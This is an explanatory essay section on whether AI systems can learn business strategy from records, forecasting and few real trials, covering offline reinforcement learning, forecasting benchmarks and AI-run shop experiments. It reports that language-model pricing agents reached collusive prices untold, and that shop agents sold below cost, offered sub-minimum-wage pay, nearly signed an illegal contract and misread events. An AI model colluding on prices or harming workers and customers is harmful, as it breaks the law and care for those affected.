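The kitchen-appliance firm's rival may have faced only two serious challengers, but companies have entered other markets many thousands of times. Company accounts, court files, letters and histories describe far more strategic decisions than any one organisation could make. If an AI system could learn strategy from these records, nobody would have to run the trials again, and premise 3 of the critics' argument would be false.

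*Offline reinforcement learning* is training of this kind. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning the best possible policy from a fixed set of past experience, without collecting more. One of their examples is medicine, where hospitals have records of many treatments but cannot let a half-trained program experiment on patients.

### From records to a policy

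Each record contains a situation (s), the action someone took (a), the reward that followed (r) and the next situation (s′). The simplest way to use such records is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a program to copy the people in the records. The program then plays roughly as well as they did.

Offline reinforcement learning also uses the rewards, so it can improve on the people it learns from. Suppose one company negotiated well with the big shops and then set bad prices, while another negotiated badly and then set good prices. A learner could combine the good negotiation with the good pricing, as long as the two companies were in similar positions between those two steps. Levine and colleagues imagine a robot that learns to make soup with onions and carrots from records of making one soup with onions and another with carrots.

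Many methods do this by estimating the value Q of each action, meaning the total reward that will follow from it:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here γ is the discount factor from the Dota 2 example, and the maximum is over every action a′ the learner could take next. Some of these actions appear nowhere in the records, so their values are guesses. As with a surrogate index, picking the highest value favours overestimates. A learner that could act would try the action, do badly and correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't, so the error remains and also inflates the values of the earlier actions that lead to that point.

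Even pure imitation can drift away from the records. Levine and colleagues describe a learner that has seen the correct action for every recorded situation and makes mistakes at a rate ε in situations like those. Over H steps, apart from a constant, the best possible guarantee allows

H²ε

mistakes. If the learner can act for itself, and an expert then labels the situations it gets into, the limit falls to Hε. For 60 monthly decisions and an error rate of 1%, that is 36 mistakes against 0.6. The difference arises because a mistake can put the learner in a situation that the experts never got into, where it no longer errs only 1% of the time. A manager who had read only about well-run market entries would have the same trouble after a first blunder.

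The usual remedy is pessimism about anything unfamiliar. In a simple version, the learner scores each action as

estimated value − β / √n

where n is the number of similar cases on record and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose imports earned 4 million on average in 100 recorded cases, and buying a local maker earned 6 million in four cases. With β at 10 million, imports score 3 million and buying scores 1 million, so the learner chooses imports. Yahoo's news program did the opposite and added a bonus for uncertainty, because it could show an article and see whether people clicked. Other methods penalise any departure from what people in the records did, as Cicero's training did in Diplomacy.

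Both remedies discourage original strategies, and if nobody has tried anything like the best one, the records may give no hint that it exists.

### When the other side can respond

*Coverage* is how far the records include the situations and actions that a new policy would lead to. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, cite earlier proofs that a pessimistic learner on its own can find the best policy even if the records cover only what that policy would do. They prove that such coverage is not enough in a game against an opponent.

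Suppose the firm and its rival compete for a fixed number of customers. Each month, each either keeps its price (A) or cuts it (B). In every month on record, both kept their prices and market shares did not change. At least two games fit these records. In one, buyers distrust cheap appliances, and in the other they want the lowest price.

| Firm's choice | Rival's choice | Change in firm's share if buyers distrust low prices | Change if buyers want low prices |
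|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 | 0 |
| A | B | +10 points | −10 points |
| B | A | −10 points | +10 points |
| B | B | 0 | 0 |

A is the right choice if buyers distrust low prices, because the firm cannot lose customers by keeping its price, whatever the rival does, but it is a mistake if buyers want low prices, because the rival can then take 10 points from the firm by cutting its own price. Records of a million more months in which both firms chose A would not help the learner tell which of the two games it is in.

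Records of the two middle rows would be enough to answer the question, without the last row. If a company that cuts its price alone loses customers, neither company has a reason to move away from A, whatever happens when both cut.

A pair of strategies is an *equilibrium* if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Cui and Du proved that learning an equilibrium from records requires them to include each side's equilibrium strategy against everything the other side might do, and that this coverage is enough. For one decision where each side has ten options and the equilibrium is a single pair of them, the records need to include 19 of the 100 combinations.

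Their proof uses a game in which only one of the four combinations is missing. The table gives the first player's reward, which the second player wants to keep low.

| | Second player's option 1 | Second player's option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First player's option 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| First player's option 2 | not on record | 0.75 |

If the missing number is 0, both players should choose option 1. If it is 1, both should choose option 2.

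Combinations of actions that are rare in the records are also a problem, according to Wang, Cao and Tang (2026) in *Rank Without an Oracle*. Suppose the firm and its rival each cut prices in 2% of recorded months, independently, so that both cut (a price war) in only 0.04% of months. A model that is wrong only about price wars will predict the records almost perfectly. But if the firm uses the model and decides to cut its price every month, price wars will happen in 2% of months, and the model's average squared error will be 50 times larger. Wang and colleagues designed a method that does not recommend a model when the records do not cover the actions the method would need to evaluate.

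These are worst cases, and real records are often better. People panic, misjudge and experiment, so the price histories of a thousand companies contain plenty of price cuts that one side made alone. The proofs also assume that the learner knows nothing about the missing combinations, but a firm that knows how shoppers responded to cheap toasters has some idea of how they would respond to cheap kettles.

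Coverage is likely to be worst where a threat has worked. If a company is so feared that nobody challenges it, the records do not show how it would respond to a challenge. Nuclear deterrence is the extreme example. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so no record shows how a nuclear-armed state responds to a nuclear attack.

### StarCraft from recordings

StarCraft II is a good test of offline learning because its players have left recordings of millions of games. In *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues trained programs on about 1.4 million games between players in roughly the top 22%, more than 30 years of play. The programs could not play during training. They began with behaviour cloning. The best ones then estimated from the game results how likely the recorded players were to win from each position, and used those estimates to choose better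 moves.

The three best programs won 90% to 93% of their games against the version of the original AlphaStar trained only to imitate people. The table gives their strength as Elo ratings. A 400-point lead in Elo means winning about ten games for each one lost.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Original AlphaStar, imitation only | 1171 |
| New program, imitation only | 1380 |
| Best new program, using results as well | 1578 |
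| Final AlphaStar, after playing against other AI players | 2968 |

About half of the gain over the old program therefore came from better imitation, and about half from using the results. The final AlphaStar was still 1,390 points ahead of the best offline program, which implies that the offline program would win about one game in 3,000 against it. The comparison is not entirely fair, because AlphaStar's training used several orders of magnitude more computing power and a separate network for each of the game's three races.

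AlphaZero's repeated cycle of search and training did not work from recordings alone. Mathieu and colleagues found that one round of search improved their program, but when they trained a new program on the moves that search had chosen and then searched again, it got worse, probably because the search favoured unfamiliar moves that it overrated. Several standard methods did no better than imitation, and one never beat the game's built-in opponent.

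Part of the problem was that the records covered only a tiny fraction of the about 10²⁶ actions a player can take at each step. Wins were also a poor guide to skill, because the loser of a professional game would easily beat the winner of a game between beginners. Company records have a similar fault, because a badly run firm can make money in a boom.

Learning only from the best players did not solve this. A program that imitated only the top players had far fewer games to learn from, so it beat the built-in opponent 65% of the time, compared with 84% for one that imitated everybody. Learning from everybody first and then from the top players' wins worked best, raising the figure to 89%.

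Later work on competitive Pokémon also found that programs played better when they learned from practice games as well as records. Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, trained programs on 475,000 battles between people. Trained on these records alone, their largest program had a 41% to 58% chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, depending on the version of the game. When they added battles that programs had played against each other, the chance rose to between 64% and 80%, and the best programs ranked in the top 10% of active players.

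The Pokémon records are incomplete and selective, as historical records often are. They show only what a spectator saw, so Grigsby and colleagues had to guess what each player knew about their own team. The website also deletes most battles within minutes unless somebody saves them, and people save the ones they find interesting.

An AI agent can sometimes learn more from other players' matches than from its own. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), the language model GLM-5.3 tried to improve its policies for three games by studying either its own matches or matches between other players. In one game, studying other players' matches helped it get past the point where it had stalled with its own. In another, it finished 19th with other players' matches and 5th with its own, and in the third it came first either way. It could also test its policy against the whole field up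 to 16 times, so it was not learning from records alone.

### What language models learn from text

Mathieu and colleagues remark that imitating StarCraft players is similar to training a language model. Pre-training is likewise behaviour cloning on an enormous body of offline data, with the next word as the action to copy. That data includes statutes, judgments, annual reports, memoirs and business-school cases. A model can learn from these who usually has to approve a contract, what lenders ask for, how trade disputes tend to end and which excuses regulators accept.

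Most of this text describes decisions from the outside, which is why Reed compares it to chess commentary. Even a complete archive would not show what would have happened if people had chosen differently. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy secretly taped the meetings in which his advisers debated air strikes and an invasion before he settled on a naval blockade. The tapes record the options and the reasons, but they can't show how an invasion would have turned out. Thirty years later, a Soviet general revealed that Soviet forces on the island had short-range nuclear weapons during the crisis, which made an invasion look far more dangerous than the advisers had realised. Evidence from the other side can therefore improve a guess about an option nobody tried.

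Records often leave out motives too. A company may announce that it cut prices to thank its customers when its real reason was to raise cash to repay a loan. A learner that treated the announcement as true would draw the wrong lesson from the results.

Failures also leave fewer traces than successes. Suppose 100 firms try a strategy and 20 succeed. If somebody writes about every success but only one failure in ten, the records will contain 20 successes and 8 failures, and the strategy will appear to work 71% of the time. Some failures leave more traces, because bankruptcies and lawsuits can open files that a healthy company would keep private. The best-known collection of company email, about half a million messages from the energy company Enron, became public because the company collapsed.

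Human strategists read the same incomplete records, but they can also ask colleagues what really happened. A language model has read far more than any of them. Results in strategy are slow and open to dispute, so it is hard to judge there how far this wider reading makes up for the gaps in the records, but researchers can measure it in forecasting.

### Questions whose answers are already known

A language model's training text ends at some date, so anything that happened afterwards is still in the future for the model. If its text ends in December, researchers can ask it in July about events in spring and score the answers at once. For a forecast probability p, a common measure is the Brier score,

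(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Reinforcement learning can use such a score as its reward, which removes the wait that makes strategy so slow to learn.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), one language model turned news articles into questions, and another removed or rewrote those that gave away the answer. The researchers then trained a fairly small model (8 billion parameters) on these questions with reinforcement learning. Its forecasts became competitive with those of much larger commercial models in accuracy and in how well its stated probabilities matched what happened.

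The main danger is *leakage*, when information from after the forecast date reaches the model and makes hindsight look like foresight. It can happen in several ways:

- **Search results.** *FutureSim* (2026), which replays the news of January to March 2026 for AI systems, found that date filters in ordinary search tools let later information through. Publishers had updated old articles, and the search rankings reflected later events.
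- **The order of the questions.** *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a model that trains on a question about who won an election and then has to forecast who will win the primaries. Sorting the questions by date helps, but it still does not reproduce the task of forecasting events much further ahead.
- **The process that checks the answers.** *Future-as-Label* (2026) therefore has a separate model look up what happened, and the model in training never sees what it found.

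Researchers also limit what the forecaster can read. The 8-billion-parameter model received only articles published at least a month before the answer was due. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) puts a language model between the forecaster and the web to block anything that appeared too late.

Some leaks get through, but their effect can be small. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) trained models to match the prices on Polymarket, a betting site, and they outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older general-purpose model. Eight of the 1,024 news summaries in the test contained the market price or a figure close to it. In the condition that gave models less information, these leaks could have changed the difference between two models by at most 0.04, while the trained models led by 0.2 to 0.3.

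### AI forecasters against people

The safest way to prevent leakage is to ask questions whose answers nobody knows yet, then wait for the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a test called ForecastBench this way. According to Epoch AI, it takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and the economy.

People still forecast better than AI in 2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that bots trailed professional forecasters by 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.101, modestly behind *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments,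 projected in February that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, so the newest AI systems were being compared with old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is reasonable. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, added that forecasters on ForecastBench see the current market price along with each market question. By August the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and none had clearly beaten that price, so a model could do well on these questions by repeating it.

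Neither objection applies to the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems answer the same questions over the same four months. On 5 September 2026 an AI won this seasonal contest for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

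The people who enter the contest are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and it does not test predictions several years ahead. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic thinks human judgement still has an edge in those. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who has worked with another of the start-ups, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting. That looks much less likely to hold than when they made the prediction, because bots that were well behind only a year or so earlier have caught up and won a tournament, though these results don't refute it.

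It is less clear how much of this skill comes from practice on past questions. Developers do, in effect, have a reset, because they can give a bot a snapshot of old data, see how it does, change its instructions and run it again with no memory of the first attempt. However, one man in Texas built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million. The bots all rely on general language models, so most of their ability probably comes from pre-training and general reasoning.

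Either way, the result is good evidence that a program can learn a lot about institutions without working in one. Telling the Future accepts that language models lack the tacit knowledge people get from living, but argues that this matters less in forecasting than it once seemed to. A model can look up how often similar events have happened, and can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week.

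### Predicting an event and causing one

A system can be excellent at forecasting what will probably happen and still give bad advice, because a strategist has to know what its own action would change.

Suppose the records cover 200 market entries, half in weak markets and half in strong ones. Firms in weak markets usually cut their prices, and firms in strong markets usually don't.

| Market | Firms that cut prices | Of these, failed | Firms that did not cut | Of these, failed |
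|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Strong | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 42 (42%) | 100 | 28 (28%) |

A forecaster that knows only whether a firm has cut its prices should put the chance of failure at 42% if it has and 28% if it hasn't. Both forecasts are correct, but a firm would be wrong to conclude from them that it should keep its prices high, because within each kind of market the firms that cut their prices failed less often.

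A learner that knows which markets were weak can correct for this by comparing like with like. If every firm cut its prices, the failure rate across all the markets would be

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%

and if none did, it would be 40%. The correction is impossible if only the managers knew that their market was weak and never wrote it down. Missing motives therefore do more harm to a strategist than to a forecaster.

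Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes how researchers are approaching the problem. A *conditional* forecast estimates how likely an event is if something else happens, such as a recession if one party wins an election. A *causal* forecast estimates whether that party's victory would cause the recession. About a year before the article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts interviewed for the article thought they were still worse than top superforecasters.

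In principle, an AI could build a causal forecast from many conditional ones by adding the other relevant facts one at a time. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to work through but not for a program. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

The institute is measuring this skill with Freeciv, a free strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change only one thing and see what difference it makes. They need these resets to test whether an AI can manage without them. Success in Freeciv would be encouraging, but it would not show that the same AI could predict how the appliance firm's rival would respond to a new factory.

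### Better records from AI advisers

Companies could also create better records than existing ones. If an AI adviser took part in a firm's important decisions, it could record what the managers knew, which options they considered, why they rejected some of them, and what happened next. An AI company could use the records from many firms to train a system to make such decisions itself. The records would include failures, and the adviser would see some of the motives that annual reports leave out.

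Early versions of this exist. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic gives a large American company forecasts of regulation in its sector and has worked for the British government.

Before each decision, an adviser could also ask for a forecast of the consequences, such as how a rival would respond if the firm cut its prices. If the firm then cut them, it might see the rival's response within weeks, long before anyone knew whether the whole venture had succeeded. Forecasts for the options the firm rejected would remain untested.

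Some deliberate randomness would help with those. When two options looked about equally good, the adviser could pick one at random and record the probability p with which it chose. If managers followed its choice, researchers could later estimate how well a different policy π would have done:

V(π) = (1/n) · Σ π(aᵢ | xᵢ) · rᵢ / p(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the situation in case i, aᵢ is the action the firm took and rᵢ is the result. If the adviser had chosen to buy a local maker in only 10% of cases, each of those cases would count ten times in judging a policy of always buying. The learner would still learn nothing about an action that had no chance of being chosen. Directors are unlikely to let a program decide at random what to do about a factory, so the method suits smaller decisions, such as which shop to approach first.

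Managers may also be less frank with a machine that keeps notes. Courts can order companies to hand over documents, so lawyers would probably tell managers not to discuss their most sensitive reasoning where the adviser can record it. The records would then lack the motives that the adviser was supposed to capture.

Learning how rivals respond to each other would be even harder. An AI company that advised both the appliance firm and its rival could see each side's private reasons and what happened when one of them changed its strategy alone, which is the coverage Cui and Du showed a learner needs. But sharing an adviser would also be an obvious way for competitors to coordinate their prices. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, partly because the software used private data from landlords who were supposed to be competing.

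## Third reply: need fewer real trials

If people can learn strategy from very few real attempts, perhaps an AI system can too. Jeff Bezos worked at a hedge fund before he founded Amazon. Lee Kuan Yew was a 35-year-old lawyer who had never run a government when he became prime minister of Singapore in 1959. Neither had a simulator to practise in, and neither could have gone back to the start if things had gone badly. In the earlier formula for years of learning, N × T / k, their number of trials, N, was close to one.

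### Skills carried over from other tasks

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020), a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, contrasts two ways of building a capable system. In the *task-based* approach, developers train the system on each task separately, as they did for Go and StarCraft. In the *generalisation-based* approach, the system handles new tasks with little or no training on them by reusing what it learned elsewhere. His example is GPT-2, an early language model that learned only to predict the next word and then set records on several other language tasks. He treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum.

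Ngo accepts much of the critics' case. He thinks that it is virtually impossible to simulate everything that matters in a chief executive's job, and that there are far too few chief executives to supply the data reinforcement learning usually needs. He still expects AI to do the job, because he thinks systems that generalise will arrive well before anyone can train one directly for it.

Founders and statesmen do not learn from nothing, as critics usually object. Evolution shaped their brains over hundreds of millions of years, and they grew up in a culture that had already worked out contracts, accounting and diplomacy. But this supports Ngo as much as it supports his critics, because he points out that almost all of this inherited training took place on tasks unlike the ones adults now do for a living. Our ancestors gathered food and quarrelled with their neighbours, for example, rather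 than running ministries. The human example is therefore good evidence that skill can transfer from very different tasks, though it is poor evidence that anyone can learn strategy from scratch.

It doesn't show that an AI's training contains an equivalent inheritance. Language models are trained on much of what people have written, and the best can now work out the rules of small unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. But Reed's doubts about transfer from reinforcement learning apply here too, and nobody knows how much of a founder's ability comes from things that people never write down.

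The human example also leaves out the failures. About half of new American businesses close within five years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the founders whom everyone can name are the ones who did well. Some of those were lucky. Suppose one founder in twenty is skilled and succeeds 40% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. After one success, the chance that a founder is skilled is

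(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 17%

After two successes in a row it is 46%, and after three it is 77%. At five years per venture, three successes take fifteen years.

Luck probably doesn't explain all of founders' success. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (Paul Gompers and colleagues, 2010) found that founders who had succeeded before were more likely to succeed than first-time founders or those who had failed before. But part of this advantage could come from the money and staff that a first success attracts.

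An AI system with only a few real trials would have the same difficulty judging its own methods. It could judge them better than the calculation implies if it looked at why a venture failed as well as whether it did. For example, a firm that loses money because a ship carrying its kettles sinks learns very little about whether its prices were right.

### Learning to set prices, slowly and quickly

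Pricing offers a rare chance to compare the two approaches on nearly the same problem. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate, but they ended up charging well above the competitive price. They kept prices high by responding to any undercutting with punishing price cuts, then gradually raising prices again.

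Each program used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of action values (the Q also used in offline reinforcement learning), with one entry for each price in each situation. After each period, it moves one entry part of the way towards the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the best next price. The basic version had two firms with 15 possible prices each, and a situation consisted of both firms' last prices, so the table covered 15 × 15 = 225 situations and had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The program has to visit each entry many times, while its rival's learning puts the old estimates out of date. The process typically took hundreds of thousands of periods.

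Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave a similar problem to language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). In each period the model read a record of recent prices, sales and profits, wrote notes for itself, and chose a price. Nobody had trained it for the task or told it to collude. In runs of 300 periods, pairs of firms using the model reached prices above the competitive level, though small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far above.

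A simulated period has no fixed length, so the waiting time in a real market would depend on how often firms change their prices. The table uses 500,000 periods as a round figure for Q-learning.

| Price changes | 500,000 periods | 300 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Once a week | about 9,600 years | nearly 6 years |
| Once a day | about 1,370 years | 10 months |
| Once an hour | 57 years | 12.5 days |
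| Once a minute | just under a year | 5 hours |

A kettle seller that changed its prices daily could use the second kind of learner, but the first would take too long. The two differ by a factor of more than a thousand, about the size of the saving Cotra imagined in her exchange with Narayanan.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Calvano and colleagues counted a program as finished only when its strategy had not changed for 100,000 periods, so no run could take less than that. A firm could also train a Q-learning program in a simulator before using it.

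A more basic reason for caution about the result is that the language model had presumably been trained on a great deal of text about price wars, so it did not have to learn by trial and error that they hurt both sides. This market also had none of the barriers the appliance firm faces, since the profit arrived after every period and the rules never changed. The experiment is strong evidence that general training can replace practice on a well-documented problem with quick feedback, but deciding whether to build a factory is less well documented, and the feedback takes five years.

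### Reasoning in place of experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think better reasoning can remove much of the need for trials. They list several ways in an online supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* A better thinker may notice that old observations already contain the answer. It may find a quicker test, run many rough tests side by side, or combine several tests into one and separate the results afterwards. It can also skip the test and build something that works whichever of its best guesses is true.

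Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. In 1919 astronomers confirmed during a solar eclipse that the sun bends starlight as the theory predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares say that careful thinkers did not need to wait for this, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. They also contrast programmers, who experiment constantly because mistakes do little harm, with the engineers of a space probe, who put far more effort into getting it right before launch.

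They concede that fast thinking eventually has to wait for the world. Someone who spends three hours on a shopping trip, two of them travelling by horse, gains less than tenfold from a car that goes ten times as fast as the horse. If a share p of a job speeds up by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For the shopping trip, the speedup is a factor of 2.5. If analysis, meetings and paperwork take up one of the appliance firm's five years, an AI that did them all instantly would shorten the venture to four years, a speedup of 1.25. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a clever planner would also look for ways to shorten the other four years. They note that the Human Genome Project finished two years early because researchers kept improving their methods and equipment.

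These examples come from physics and engineering, where the thing under study does not react. Mercury's orbit did not change when Einstein explained it, but the appliance firm's rival might build a new factory on hearing that the firm was planning one. Old observations are also less reliable for understanding people, since they often leave out the reasons behind a decision. Some of the methods still apply. The firm can test kettle advertisements on thousands of shoppers at once, and it can prepare for several guesses by renting a warehouse, though keeping options open costs money.

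Thane Ruthenis makes a more general argument in the essay *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*. He defines a *heuristic* as the knowledge that a certain action tends to achieve a certain goal in a certain environment. The best heuristic then depends only on how the environment works and what the goal is, so someone who already knows both learns nothing more by acting in the environment. For example, a person who has just heard the rules of tic-tac-toe can see that the centre is a good first square without playing a game. On this view, experience is useful only because it reveals how the environment works, and any other source of that information will do as well.

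A learner that knows the rules may still need a lot of practice to play well. AlphaZero had the complete rules of chess from the start, but needed 44 million games to become superhuman. Ruthenis allows for this by saying that practice is often the most efficient method, and AlphaZero practised entirely inside a computer. His argument therefore still holds for real trials. A learner with a full and accurate account of how a market works could practise in simulation.

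Critics in the comments replied that nobody has such an account. One said that nobody could play a worn pinball machine expertly on the first attempt after seeing only a photograph, because the photograph wouldn't show the dents in the table or the weak spots in the bumpers. The same critic also worked out that a clever learner would not need the thousands of games a person plays. It could roll the ball over every part of the table, film it, and calculate the rest. Ruthenis agreed with that much, since measuring the table is another way of learning how it works. He also thinks existing data often contain more than people have extracted, and points to AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that learned to predict protein shapes from records biologists already had.

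So the two sides are closer than the essay's title suggests. Both expect a better reasoner to need fewer trials, but the critic argues that it will always need some. For the appliance firm, the counterparts of the dents in the pinball table are facts such as how much money its rival could afford to lose in a price war. The firm can learn some of these facts from published accounts, former employees and talks with the big shops. It may discover others only when it cuts its prices, and the rival has an interest in hiding them.

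### Many copies that share what they learn

When an executive retires, most of what she learned goes with her, because experience is hard to pass on between people. Thousands of copies of an AI system, however, could work in different firms, report what happened, and all start the next month with the lessons from every site. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo calls copying the obvious next step once somebody has trained a capable system, because copies are so cheap.

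Pooling raises k in the formula. It helps most when the learner can plan its tests in advance. To find the port's rule among 1,000 candidates, the firm needed about ten shipments, each halving the list. If each result took a month, sending them one at a time would take ten months. But the firm could number the candidates in binary, which takes ten digits, and design each shipment to reveal one digit of the right candidate's number. Ten copies of the system could then send all ten shipments on the same day and have the answer in a month. This assumes that such shipments exist and that officials don't become suspicious.

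Rare events are another advantage. Suppose that each year one firm in a thousand suffers a hostile takeover bid of an unusual kind. A manager who spends 40 years in one firm has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁴⁰ ≈ 4%

of ever seeing one. A system working in 10,000 firms would see about ten a year.

More copies do not make any single result arrive sooner. If a strategy needs six rounds of improvement, each taking five years and building on the results of the last, it takes 30 years with one copy or a million. Ngo makes a similar point in the interview. He imagines 10,000 of the best scientists thinking a thousand times faster and expects astonishing progress, but adds that they would not be able to engage with the outside world nearly as easily. Pooling also does not solve the earlier problem of shocks, such as a recession, that hit all the firms together.

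Copies of a model also share its blind spots. Anthropic had an AI agent run a small shop, then appointed a second agent as chief executive to stop the first from giving away too much. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the second agent approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused such requests. Both agents ran on the same model, so the second had many of the weaknesses it was supposed to correct.

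### From a simulated vending machine to real shops

That shop belongs to a series of experiments that test how well general AI systems run a business with little or no training for it. The start-up Andon Labs began with a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gave language models $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The model had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. Another language model wrote the suppliers' replies. A formula calculated sales by adjusting each product's normal sales for price, weather, day of the week and the variety on offer. For a product with a price elasticity of −2, for example, charging 10% above the usual price would cut sales by about 20%.

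The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs. A person who tried the task once, for five hours and without preparation, finished with $844. In its best run, the model tracked the average sales of each product and identified weekends as busier. Its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. In its shortest run, it acted as if an order had arrived when it hadn't, failed to stock the machine and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept appearing, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's memory filled up.

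Those models and the test itself are now old. *AutoVend* (2026), which presents a newer simulation, describes a second version of Vending-Bench, which lasts a simulated year, and an "Arena" in which several agents compete, each with its own machine. Andon Labs gets only one run from each of its real shops, but it runs a model through the simulated business hundreds of times, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*.

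Anthropic and Andon Labs opened the first of these, Project Vend, in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. A version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, a newer model than the winner of the simulation, ran the store under the name Claudius and lost money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* describes an agent that was good at finding unusual products but bad at making a profit on them. Employees talked it into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

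The customers in Vending-Bench couldn't have done this, because they are simulated with a formula and can't haggle. Anthropic's staff were looking for weaknesses, so they were harder customers than most shops have. But a strategist's rivals look for weaknesses too, so this part of the experiment matters most for real-world strategy.

The second phase went much better. Anthropic reports that with newer models, weeks with a loss largely disappeared and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was to make Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The agents still made mistakes that a cautious person would avoid. Claudius and its AI boss were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour,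 well below California's minimum wage. In another case, it accepted a staff member's unsupported claim about a vote and announced a human colleague as the new chief executive.

The improvement is only weak evidence that AI can learn from few trials, because people did most of the learning. Anthropic's staff saw what had gone wrong, wrote new instructions and added tools, such as a record of what each item had cost. Nobody trained the model to run a shop. The improvement does show that a better general model and a few months of human attention can turn a loss-making shop into one that usually covers its costs, without anything like a million practice shops.

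The trials of 2026 gave AI agents more to do and have gone worse. In April, Andon Labs opened a gift shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, with $100,000 and an agent called Luna in charge of stock, prices and human staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. After five months, just over $60,000 was left and sales had totalled about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* instead describes the shop as "down $62,000" after four months, perhaps because someone mistook the remaining balance for the loss.

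The smaller loss figure is probably too low. Over the five months, rent at $7,500 a month and about $20,000 for the AI come to about $57,500. If the shop had spent only $60,000 in all, that would leave about $2,500 for stock and wages, so Andon Labs must be paying some of the bills from elsewhere. Sales of about $4,000 a month would not cover even the rent.

A Stockholm café run by an agent called Mona has had similar trouble. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove, and then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, an Israeli news report, says that Mona spent about $38,000 against $9,000 of revenue while running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and began cutting its orders after Andon Labs switched it to GPT-5.5. The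 smaller orders did not bring in customers. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

The missing reset again makes it hard to say how much of this is the AI's fault. Many new shops run by people lose money in their first months, and nobody opened a second shop on the same street with a human manager for comparison.

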